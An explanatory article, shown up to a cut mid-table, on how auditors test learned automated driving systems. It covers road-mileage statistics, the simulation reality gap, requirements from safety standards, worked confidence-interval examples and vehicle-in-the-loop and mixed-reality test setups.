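# Auditing learned driving systems by alternating simulated and real-world tests

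## Why learned driving systems are tested both in simulation and on the road

An automated driving system is the software and hardware that does some or all of a vehicle's driving. The term covers both a lane-keeping assistant that needs an attentive driver and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts such systems into levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system drives everywhere and in all conditions). A level 4 system needs no human help within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic it is designed for.

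Many driving systems contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Checking whether a car with such a system is safe requires testing, either in simulation or with a real vehicle on a track or public road. Neither kind of test is enough alone, for different reasons, so an audit alternates between the two. An audit is a structured examination, by someone other than the developers, of whether the system meets stated requirements.

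### From camera image to brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead. The car's camera records an image as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A perception network converts the grid into a list of objects and their positions, including the pedestrian. Many cars combine camera data with readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The next stage, prediction, estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning then selects a path and a speed, here a full stop, and control converts the plan into brake pressure. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) add localisation, which determines the car's position on a map. They judge that AI is predominant in localisation, perception and planning, and somewhat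 less so in control.

If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 16 metres before it must start braking, which it covers in just under 1.2 seconds. The brakes therefore have to engage within 1.2 seconds of the first image of the pedestrian.

A system built in these separate stages is modular. An end-to-end system replaces the stages with one learned model that maps sensor data to driving commands or to a path for the car to follow. In a modular system, an auditor can open the list of objects and see whether a late stop began with a missed pedestrian or with a poor plan. An end-to-end model may offer no such list, which leaves the driving itself as the main evidence. But even in a modular system, a perception network can score well by itself while the car still stops too late. Intermediate designs also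 exist. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a page by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes cars in which an AI system controls steering, brakes and accelerator directly and others in which conventional software processes the AI system's output first.

### Why reading the code does not settle it

In ordinary software, an auditor can find the line that makes the car brake when an obstacle is closer than some distance, and can trace what happens on either side of that threshold. A neural network's code has no such line. It consists mostly of multiplications and additions repeated in layers, and the behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. An auditor can read every weight and still not know what the network will output for an image outside that set.

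Vasilios Danos, who tests AI at the German firm TÜViT, said in TÜV NORD's *How do you test AI?* (2022) that pedestrian detection has trouble with people in colourful hats, "for whatever reason". No programmer wrote a rule about hats, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the rules. Danos's team starts from conditions known to cause trouble, such as certain kinds of light for traffic-sign recognition, and narrows them down until it finds the point where the network goes wrong. Methods for explaining a network's outputs can guide that search but not replace it.

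Developers search in much the same way, and far more often than any auditor can. But they test to find and fix faults, and they choose the tests and decide when to stop. An auditor starts from a requirement and has to defend each verdict (the pass or fail result of one test against a stated criterion) to people who do not take the developer's word. Audits also differ in how much manufacturers know about the tests beforehand. Euro NCAP, the independent European programme that rates new cars, announces its procedures in advance, so manufacturers can design with the expected results in mind. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to the standard test dummy but not to pedestrians who dress or look different. Newer European rules set requirements over a range of conditions without limiting the possible test cases, and they let authorities retest cars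 already on sale.

As Danos put it, a test can give the probability that the AI gets things wrong, but the authorities must then judge whether that risk is tolerable.

### How far road driving can go

The obvious way to estimate such a probability is to drive the car in real traffic and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how much driving this would take. In the simplest case, the report assumes that no deaths occur during testing and calculates how much driving is needed to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

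Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of a mile without a death is 1 − p, and the probability of n such miles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now suppose that the car is in truth no better than the benchmark. For 95% confidence, a clean run of n miles should then be so unlikely that it would happen by luck only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

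n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3.0 / p

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a learned driving system's death rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln 0.05, or 2.996, divided by the death rate per mile). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

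The benchmark has moved little since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, puts the fatality rate at 1.10, which would require 272 million miles. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the agency's national figure for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. That raises the required distance to 294 million miles, because the proof takes more miles when human drivers are safer.

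A record with no deaths is also the most favourable case. If one death occurs during testing, then by the same reasoning the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock then considered two harder questions, and for each they also calculated the distances needed for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| What the driving should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
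|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the benchmark, with no failures in the test (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% better than human drivers' (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Distances of this order were out of reach in 2016, but one company has now driven them. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently compared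 about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in four cities and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Both results fit the table, where tens of millions of miles are enough to detect a large difference in a common outcome.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French press report, says that the company does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. Waymo's total also cannot be compared directly with the 275 million, because the national rate covers every kind of road and vehicle, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. The company advises against using a national average.

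A deeper problem is that the formula treats p as one fixed number. A fleet's total combines miles from successive software releases, and each release may have its own p. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that software changes can require renewed evidence. The problem is acute for learned components, because retraining can change weights throughout the network and alter its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect. Clubic reports that Waymo added 50 million miles in the three months to the end of June. Even at that pace, a developer would have to freeze the software for more than sixteen months to collect 275 million miles on one version.

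Evidence from those miles would also come too late to decide whether to release the car, because the people on the road would bear the risk while it accumulated. Waymo judges each software release by other methods before deployment and treats its crash record as validation after the fact.

### How simulation can mislead

Simulation removes most of these obstacles. A scenario describes a road, its conditions and the road users on it as they change over time. An auditor can run one thousands of times in parallel without endangering anyone. The auditor can have the pedestrian step out at 30 metres, then at 29, then at dusk in the rain, and can rerun the whole set after a software change.

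But every simulated result depends on models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car. The reality gap is the difference between the results of a simulated test and the matching real test. It can make a verdict wrong in two ways, and the pedestrian example shows both. If the real system needs one second from first image to braking, the car stops on a dry road after about 28 metres, with 2 metres to spare.

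A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality. If the simulator draws pedestrians so crudely that the network takes 1.3 seconds to recognise one, the simulated car needs 32 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. Engineers may then spend weeks trying to fix the network when the fault is in the simulator.

False confidence occurs when the system passes a test in simulation but fails it in reality. For example, on a damp road the real car may brake at only 5.5 metres per second squared while the simulator still assumes 7. The simulated car then stops in time, but the real one needs more than 31 metres and does not. False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm and harder to find. An auditor who repeats only the simulated failures on a real car will catch false alarms but miss every case of false confidence, so the sample of repeated tests has to include simulated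 passes.

Better graphics or physics do not necessarily correct either error. Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of what it represents, and a simulator can have high fidelity in properties that do not affect the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests. About three quarters of them tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported measures from more than one of four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Reporting measures from several families does not by itself establish that a given discrepancy changes a verdict. Auditors should measure the gap for each claim by running the same scenarios in simulation and in the real world.

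Some computer tests are open-loop: they feed the system a fixed recording and score its outputs, often by how far the planned path lies from the path a human driver took. They leave out an essential part of driving, which closed-loop tests include: the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. Suppose the human driver in a recording braked for a pedestrian. If the system under test plans to carry on at 50 km/h, the next recorded image still comes from a car that is slowing down, and the collision never happens. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), notes that they can also penalise valid alternatives. For example, a planner that steers safely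 around an obstacle loses points if the human driver braked instead.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same driving models. Among seven models, the one with the smallest path error had the second-worst closed-loop driving score. The researchers report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. The seven pairs of numbers they print give an even weaker correlation of about −0.14. A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the drivable area and rewards progress, predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models, where +1 would be perfect. But one very cautious model came third on that score and only fifth in closed-loop driving.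 Eight models are a small sample, and the closed-loop tests ran in a simulator, so the reality gap adds to any disagreement found here. Open-loop scores need few resources and are repeatable, so an auditor can use them to screen a new software version, but judging whether the car stops for a pedestrian requires a closed-loop test.

### The order of an audit

Simulation supplies the number and variety of tests that road driving cannot, and the real vehicle shows how far to trust them. An audit that uses both proceeds in this order:

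1. The auditor states the requirement in a form that a test can fail, for example that within named speeds, light and weather the car stops short of a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead.
2. The auditor chooses the setup, which may be anything from software alone to a real car that brakes for virtual pedestrians.
3. The auditor builds the simulation, or takes over the developer's, and checks its models of sensors, brakes and road users against measurements.
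4. After the simulated runs, the auditor repeats selected tests on a vehicle, passes as well as failures, and compares the outcomes.
5. The auditor combines the simulated and real results into one estimate of how often the system fails the requirement, giving the simulated results more weight where the two sets agree.
6. Those responsible for the requirement revise it where the tests exposed a gap or an ambiguity, and the developers correct the system or its training data.
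7. The auditor tests the changed system again, including the earlier tests whose results the change could have altered.

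## Turning a requirement into a test that can be failed

An audit begins with a requirement specific enough for a test to show that the car fails it. No test result could contradict "The car shall recognise pedestrians reliably", because it doesn't specify which pedestrians, in what light, or how many misses are too many. Auditors often receive requirements in roughly this form because the standards behind them have to apply to every make of car.

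### Where requirements come from

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that authorities and testing organisations refer to technical standards when they judge a manufacturer's safety concept, so the standards affect approval at least indirectly.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts, such as a brake controller that loses power. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily someone can control it. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest, and the recommended methods become stricter as the level rises.

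ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera and a network may both work as built and still fail to detect a pedestrian in a colourful hat. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements and guidance for AI systems in road vehicles. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for fully autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use.

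None of the four sets a minimum accuracy for a pedestrian detector or a sign reader. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, notes that ISO 26262 lacks test methods for machine learning and that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system can reach a given ASIL. Two CARIAD engineers propose rating test methods by how effectively they show properties such as robustness. The more effective the methods, the higher the ASIL a developer may claim. Teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme, and one developer there expects it to reduce time-consuming tests in the vehicle. An auditor should be wary of that reduction, because the vehicle tests are the check on all the earlier work.

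Approval authorities also lack a frame of reference for auditing the development of such systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks international vehicle rules.

### A catalogue of 50 requirements

One attempt to supply such a frame came from BSI, the car-parts supplier ZF and TÜViT. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) presents the project's final results, including 50 requirements or best practices for learned components in vehicles. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, a 2023 conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes how the team wrote them. The team extracted the parts of existing safety and security standards that were relevant to AI and reworded or extended them for neural networks. Some requirements apply to the entire system and others only to the AI subsystem. Each has a rating for every ASIL, so an auditor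 can select those that suit the risk. The catalogue does not cover fairness or privacy.

The team distinguishes two kinds of requirement by how an auditor checks them. For a metric-based requirement, the auditor measures something, such as the share of traffic signs that a network classifies correctly. For an evidence-based requirement, the auditor examines documents, code or data, for example to establish how the developers divided their images between training and testing. Some requirements need both kinds of check.

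The auditor first sets any parameters that the requirement leaves open and writes down the reason for each choice. The auditor then describes the tests to run or the evidence to examine. Finally, the auditor compares the findings with the criterion and gives a verdict.

To try this out, the team compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic-sign assistant, which only displays signs to the driver. Other candidates, such as collision avoidance and the detection of road users, had high safety relevance. The assistant's is low, but it was simple enough to test with the available resources. The team also built the system it audited, so the trial demonstrates a procedure, and its verdicts do not apply to any product on the road.

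### Requirement 7: reading signs in heavy rain

Requirement 7 reads: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." Nobody can fail a system on that sentence until someone has decided what performance means, which worst case applies and how much error to allow. The team made these choices:

| Open term | Choice in the trial | What the choice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Share of sign images classified correctly | Whether the car finds the sign in the camera image at all |
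| Worst case | Simulated heavy rain | Fog, low sun, dirt on the lens, other strengths of rain |
| Allowed error | Accuracy must exceed 90% | How much harm each misread sign could do |

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network with 18 layers. The team trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of photographs of 43 types of sign. It classified more than 99% of images correctly in ordinary conditions, according to the BSI presentation *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023). For the audit, the team took images the network had not trained on, added heavy rain with an open-source image library and counted the correct answers. The network got 2,031 of 2,580 images right, or 78.7%, which is below the threshold, so it failed the test. The drop is unsurprising because the training images included no artificially altered copies,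 such as pictures with added rain.

The team then interpreted the same requirement differently and replaced the rain with an attack that calculates pixel changes to mislead the network. Accuracy fell to 21.4%, so the network failed this test too. One sentence in a catalogue can produce a separate test for each worst case, and the auditor has to list those cases before testing starts.

#### How certain is the fail?

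A different set of 2,580 images would have given a slightly different score. Writing p for the measured accuracy and n for the number of images, the usual 95% interval for the true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.787 ± 1.96 × √(0.787 × 0.213 / 2,580) = 0.787 ± 0.016

or 77.1 to 80.3%. If the auditor repeated the whole test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Even the upper end is almost ten percentage points below the threshold.

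The calculation assumes that the images are independent draws from the conditions the requirement covers, so that an error on one image does not make an error on another more likely. Successive frames from one drive past a sign break this assumption. As an extreme case, suppose the images came in runs of 30 near-identical frames, so that the 2,580 images showed only 86 separate signs. The interval would then widen to roughly 70 to 87%. The system would still fail, but a failing result closer to 90% might no longer be conclusive. The interval also does not account for any difference between simulated and real rain, and adding more images would not reveal one.

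Now take an invented test in real rain. The auditor photographs 50 signs in a downpour, and the classifier reads 46 of them correctly, or 92%. The formula above is unreliable for small samples with scores near 100%, so the auditor uses Wilson's interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A score of 46 correct out of 50 images, or 92%, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81 to 97%. The score is above the 90% threshold, but the true accuracy could easily be below it. With 50 images, only a perfect score would put the whole interval above 90%, and only 40 or fewer correct answers would put it wholly below. Any score from 41 to 49 is inconclusive. If the score stayed at 92%, the auditor would need about 865 images to confirm that the accuracy exceeds 90%.

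The classifier, with 46 out of 50 correct, would pass the team's own rule of accuracy above 90%, but worse classifiers would often pass too. A classifier with a true accuracy of 85% gets at least 46 out of 50 right in about one test in nine, and if its developer could repeat the test five times with fresh images, it would have a 45% chance of passing at least once. The auditor should therefore fix the number of images and attempts in advance, and state whether the score itself or the lower end of its interval has to exceed the threshold.

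#### What an average can hide

The total of 2,580 is 60 times 43, which suggests that the team tested 60 images of each sign type. With equal numbers, a classifier that misread every image of four sign types and made no other errors would score 39/43, or 90.7%, and pass, even if one of the four was the stop sign. An auditor can prevent this by setting a minimum for each important sign as well as for the average. That takes more images, because 54 correct answers out of 60 give an interval of about 80 to 95%.

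### Requirement 30: checking evidence instead of measuring

Requirement 30 reads: "The training, test and evaluation datasets shall be independent from each other." If test images closely resemble training images, a network can score well on them and do much worse on the road. The requirement had no parameters left to set, so the team moved directly to examining the evidence. The source code showed that, before training began, the developers had split the images into three sets with no images in common. The sets also appeared to follow the same distribution, meaning they had a similar mix of images, and the system passed.

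Sets that share no images may still not be independent. A developer might split the frames of one video at random, leaving test frames that are nearly identical to training frames. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against this and say that images from a single recorded scene should not appear in different sets. An auditor can turn this warning into a test that the system fails if any recording contributes images to more than one set. The auditor needs the recording number of every image and should also search for near-identical pairs, since the numbers may be wrong. The audit plan should say in advance what happens if the developer has kept no such records, because otherwise the auditor may treat missing records as a pass.

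An auditor should check requirement 30 before testing requirement 7, because overlap between the training and test sets would inflate the accuracy measured in the rain. Requirement 33, on explaining the network's decisions, needs both measurement and evidence.

### Who sets the threshold, and on what grounds

Alagarswamy and colleagues chose the 90% figure in the rain test themselves, reasoning that heavy rain is common in Germany and that a driver-assistance function with 90% accuracy would still be reliable enough. They present the figure only as an example. They write that in a real audit, experts in the field must justify the value, which can depend on the operational design domain, the level of automation and any safeguards in the rest of the system.

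The ASIL helps the auditor decide which requirements to apply, but it does not supply the number. Requirement 7 has the same wording and the same "highly recommended" rating at all four levels. The same requirement could therefore apply to a sign reader that only informs the driver and to one that helps control the car's speed, although an error by the second could do far more harm.

An auditor can justify a threshold by working backwards from how the car uses the classifier's output. Suppose the car photographs each sign five times and accepts a reading when at least three images agree. If each image has a 78.7% chance of being read correctly and the errors are independent, at least three of the five readings will be right for about 93% of signs. The classifier that failed a 90% threshold per image would then pass a 90% threshold per sign. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a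 drop on the lens can spoil all five images. If the car also misses one sign in ten in heavy rain, it would read only about 84% of signs correctly. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if the auditor states whether it applies to an image, a sign or a journey.

The pass mark could also be based on human performance. Kalra and Paddock's calculation used the death rate of American drivers as its benchmark, but a single scenario needs a more specific one. In the example of the pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, a driver who brakes after one second stops just in time, but one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. Whether "as good as a human" requires the car to stop therefore depends on which human the authority means. The average over all drivers is a weak standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a machine is never drunk or distracted.

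A comparison with people must also use the same conditions. For the rain test, people would need to read the same rainy images, with the same time to look at them. A system can have fewer crashes than people overall and still miss pedestrians whom any driver would see, so a comparison of averages should not replace minimum requirements for individual scenarios.

A third approach starts from the risk to the people affected. PRISSMA, a French project on AI-based transport systems, calls for manufacturers to document that their systems are "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users throughout the systems' lifetime. It also calls for manufacturers and authorities to have set parameters for the traffic scenarios, which would make it harder for a developer to choose easy ones. But deciding which risks are unreasonable means judging how much harm is acceptable, and a test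 engineer has no special authority to do that. A sensible arrangement is for the developer to propose a threshold with reasons, for outside experts to challenge it and for the responsible authority to decide. They should do this before anyone has seen a result, because a developer who knows the system scored 88% is likely to argue for a threshold it passes, such as 85%.

### What practitioners expect of a robustness audit

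Requirement 7 concerns robustness, the ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions change. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) propose what any robustness audit should include, whether the system drives a car or reads medical images. They call these meta-requirements because each applies to the auditing method, not the AI system.

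The researchers screened 2,890 publication records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 meta-requirements from them. One is that the audit must define its claim, the system's boundary, the disturbances it covers and the reasons for any exclusions. Another is that thresholds must suit the risks of the field where the system will be used. Others concern the auditor's independence and access to data, the validation of selected failures across different parts of the system, and reassessment when the model or its surroundings change.

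The rain trial meets only some of these standards. It had a criterion and a repeatable procedure, but the threshold was a placeholder, and nobody outside the team reviewed it. The trial also tested only the classifier, so it could not show how the rest of a car would respond to a misread sign.

Owotogbe and colleagues then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the 43 statements. They received 143 responses and kept 128. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". The researchers classed 41 statements as strongly supported, meaning at least 75% of the ratings were favourable and the median was at least 4 out of 5. The other two had somewhat less support.

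These figures show that practitioners object to little on the list, but they are weaker evidence that the list improves audits. Only 8.3% of those invited replied, probably the people most interested in the subject, and it is easy to agree that data should be of good quality or that tools should be simple to use. The list's effectiveness in real audits has not yet been tested.

The written comments were more revealing. Two respondents pointed out that the list did not address components from outside the organisation, so the researchers added a 44th meta-requirement, which the participants did not rate. It requires auditors to identify external models, data, software and services, and to state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. This matters for cars because manufacturers often buy cameras and perception software from suppliers. If the supplier will not release its training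 data, the auditor cannot check requirement 30 and has to say so in the verdict.

### From the catalogue to a car

The trial used simulated rain, and its classifier ran outside any vehicle. Alagarswamy and colleagues called for real-world tests of the most interesting requirements, using actual hardware and test facilities, because only such tests can properly show how feasible and informative the requirements are. According to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024 with the same three partners. Von Twickel said its aims included applying the requirements to industry-grade systems and producing a technical guideline for vehicle approval. In January 2025, BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), which cover a closely related subject, to the United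 Nations working party on automated vehicles.

The catalogue's three steps also work for a whole car. For the pedestrian requirement, an auditor might fill in the open terms like this:

| Open term | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System under test | The complete car, with a named software version |
| Conditions | 50 km/h, dry road, daylight; a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead |
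| Range to cover | Adults and children, different clothing, different walking speeds |
| Failure in one run | The car touches the pedestrian |
| Criterion for the verdict | 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in contact |
| Grounds for the 1% | A written justification, accepted by the authority before testing |

The number of runs follows from the same formula as the miles without a death: n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01), or 299 runs without contact. If one run ends in contact, the auditor needs 473 in total, and the plan must specify in advance whether the test may be extended this way. The runs must also vary across the stated range, because a simulator that repeats one scene 299 times may produce the same result each time, which is no more informative than a single run.

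On a test track, each run needs a driver or safety operator, a dummy and time to reset the scene. After twenty such runs without contact, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so most of the 299 runs will have to be simulated.

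## Choosing which parts of a test are real

A single test often has both simulated and real parts, so an auditor who simulates most of the 299 runs still has to choose which parts to simulate. The pedestrian test, for example, could use a real car that brakes for a virtual pedestrian, or a virtual car that takes its commands from a real control computer.

### Six components of a test

In their review of reality-gap studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe every test setup by six components:

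- scenario, here in the narrow sense of the road and the environmental conditions
- actors, meaning the other road users and their behaviour
- perception, which covers the sensors and the data they supply to the driving software
- localisation, the estimate of the car's own position and motion
- actuation, which covers steering, brakes, throttle and the car's physical response to them
- control computer, the hardware that runs the driving software, together with that software

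The usual names for test setups correspond roughly to these combinations:

| Component | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Track | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Simulated | Simulated | Real surface under the tyres, virtual surroundings | Real, sometimes with virtual additions | Real, but staged | Real |
| Actors | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Virtual, sometimes alongside real ones | Dummies and trained drivers | Real |
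| Perception | Simulated | Usually simulated | Simulated | Real sensor data with virtual objects added | Real | Real |
| Localisation | Simulated | Usually simulated | Real position, often from test equipment | Real position, often from test equipment | Real | Real |
| Actuation | Simulated | Usually simulated | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Control computer | Real software on an ordinary computer | Real | Real, or a stand-in | Real, or a stand-in | Real | Real |

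The word "usually" is there because a test's name does not determine which parts are real. One hardware-in-the-loop bench may include only the real control computer, while another adds a real camera or steering motor. Of the 235 studies in the review, 48 simulated everything and three used real content throughout. The rest combined the two, and 37 of the combinations occurred only once. An auditor should therefore ask for a filled-in column of this table instead of relying on the test's name.

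The word "real" also needs care. A recorded street scene is real sensor data, but it allows only an open-loop test.

### A vehicle-in-the-loop test, step by step

Marliere, Habib and colleagues, in *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process*, describe a setup that the vehicle-testing company UTAC used in the French PRISSMA project. The system under test was Openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It drove a real car through a virtual world:

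1. An inertial measurement system in the car measures its position and speed.
2. Software converts the position into the simulator's coordinates and moves a virtual car to the matching place.
3. The simulator calculates what sensors on the virtual car would detect, including the camera image.
4. Openpilot processes this data and decides how to steer, accelerate or brake.
5. A purpose-written program translates the decision into messages for a computer in the boot, which takes the place of the car's own driver-assistance controller.
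6. The real car carries out the command, and the cycle starts again with its new position.

Because the brakes, tyres and steering are real, the test can reveal whether the car responds sluggishly to a correct command. It cannot show whether a real camera would have seen the obstacle, or reveal a fault in the controller that the computer in the boot replaces.

### A mixed-reality test, step by step

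Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a mixed-reality test around a small model car on an indoor track:

1. Four infrared cameras locate reflective markers on the car 100 times a second. The markers give its pose, meaning its position and the direction it faces.
2. The simulator gives the virtual car the same pose, so that its virtual camera looks from the same point as the real one.
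3. The simulator draws only the virtual objects, such as an obstacle, and leaves the rest of the image transparent.
4. A mixing program lays this image over the live camera picture. For the depth sensor, it compares the real and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one. Both processes run 50 times a second.
5. The driving software receives the mixed data and issues commands.
6. The real car moves, the infrared cameras measure its new pose, and the cycle repeats.

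For their vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the researchers gave the software a completely simulated view instead of a mixed one. In both setups, the driving software ran on a workstation beside the track to keep the delay short, so the tests don't measure how it would perform on a computer inside the car.

### How much delay a test can tolerate

Measuring the car's pose, drawing the scene and delivering the image all take time, during which the real car keeps moving. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres a second, or 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Even with no other delay, a pose measured 100 times a second can be up to 14 centimetres behind the car, and an image produced 50 times a second can be up to 28 centimetres behind.

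In the pedestrian example, a car that needs one second to start braking has about 170 milliseconds to spare on a dry road. If the test equipment adds more delay than that, a car that would have stopped in reality hits the virtual pedestrian, and the auditor records a false alarm.

The equipment can compensate for the delay by drawing the scene from where the car will be when the image arrives. If the prediction assumes constant speed over 100 milliseconds while the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it is off by only 3.5 centimetres. A delay that varies from image to image is harder to correct, so the auditor should ask for the longest delay as well as the average.

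A test can also have too little delay. A real camera needs time to expose an image and send it on. If the simulator skips this step and feeds images directly to the driving software, the car reacts sooner in the test than it would on the road. The aim is to match the real sensor's delay.

### What each setup reveals, hides and costs

| Setup | Can reveal | Hides | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
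| Software-in-the-loop | Poor decisions across thousands of variations | Hardware faults and anything the models omit | Building and maintaining the simulator | No physical danger, but false confidence |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Overload, delays and communication faults in the real computer | Tyre grip and, usually, real sensor data | A test bench that has to run in real time | Little beyond the laboratory |
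| Vehicle-in-the-loop | How the real car responds to commands | How real sensors perceive the scene | A car, an empty track and the work of connecting them to the simulator | Sudden manoeuvres, and no reaction to real obstacles missing from the simulator |
| Mixed reality | How the system handles real sensor data in a dangerous scene | Errors in the way virtual objects fit into the real view | The same, plus live mixing of sensor data | Sudden manoeuvres for objects nobody on board can see |
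| Track | How the complete car behaves in a repeatable scene | The variety of real streets and people | Staff, dummies, track time and resetting | Injury to test staff |
| Public road | Situations that nobody thought to stage | Rare events that happen not to occur | Many hours of driving for each informative event | Injury to the public |

In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues rate public-road testing as costly, but less so than track testing. That comparison can mislead an auditor who needs to test a rare event, because a track team can stage a child running into the road twenty times in a day, while a car in traffic may drive for months before that happens.

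In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the driving software of a real car receives only simulated data. The car may brake hard on an empty track for a simulated lorry, or drive towards a real person who has wandered onto the track. The tests therefore need a closed track and a safety driver who can always override the system.

Changing one component at a time can also help locate a fault. Marliere and colleagues recommend hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop tests when it is unclear whether bad behaviour comes from the driving function or from a poor model. For example, if a simulated car runs wide in a bend but a real car with the same software and the same simulated sensor data does not, the simulator's model of the car is the first thing to examine.

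### A rule for choosing

When a claim is about a particular component, the test must use the real component or a model of it that someone has checked separately under the conditions in the claim. The auditor can simulate the other components as long as errors in those simulations cannot change the verdict.

#### "Brakes in time on wet asphalt"

This claim depends mainly on actuation and the road surface. A vehicle-in-the-loop test on a watered track suits it well because it uses real tyres and asphalt but can use a virtual pedestrian, so a failure injures nobody.

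To use software-in-the-loop instead, the auditor needs a checked model of braking on that surface. A short calculation shows how accurate it has to be. A car that starts to brake after one second has travelled 13.9 of the 30 metres, which leaves 16.1. To stop within that distance, it must brake at

v² / 2d = 13.9² / (2 × 16.1) = 6.0 metres per second squared

If the model predicts 7.5 and its error is at most 0.5, the simulated pass is credible. If it predicts 6.3 with the same maximum error, the real car might brake at 5.8 and hit the pedestrian, so the auditor has to test it.

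"In time" also includes the time the car takes to notice the pedestrian, and a watered track under a clear sky does not show how rain affects the camera. It is tempting to test detection and braking separately, but two passes can conceal a failure. Suppose the system needs 0.8 seconds to start braking in clear weather and 1.0 seconds in rain:

| Test | Start of braking | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Verdict at 30 metres |
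|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet track, clear view | 0.8 s | 5.5 | 28.7 m | Pass |
| Dry track, simulated rain in the camera image | 1.0 s | 7 | 27.7 m | Pass |
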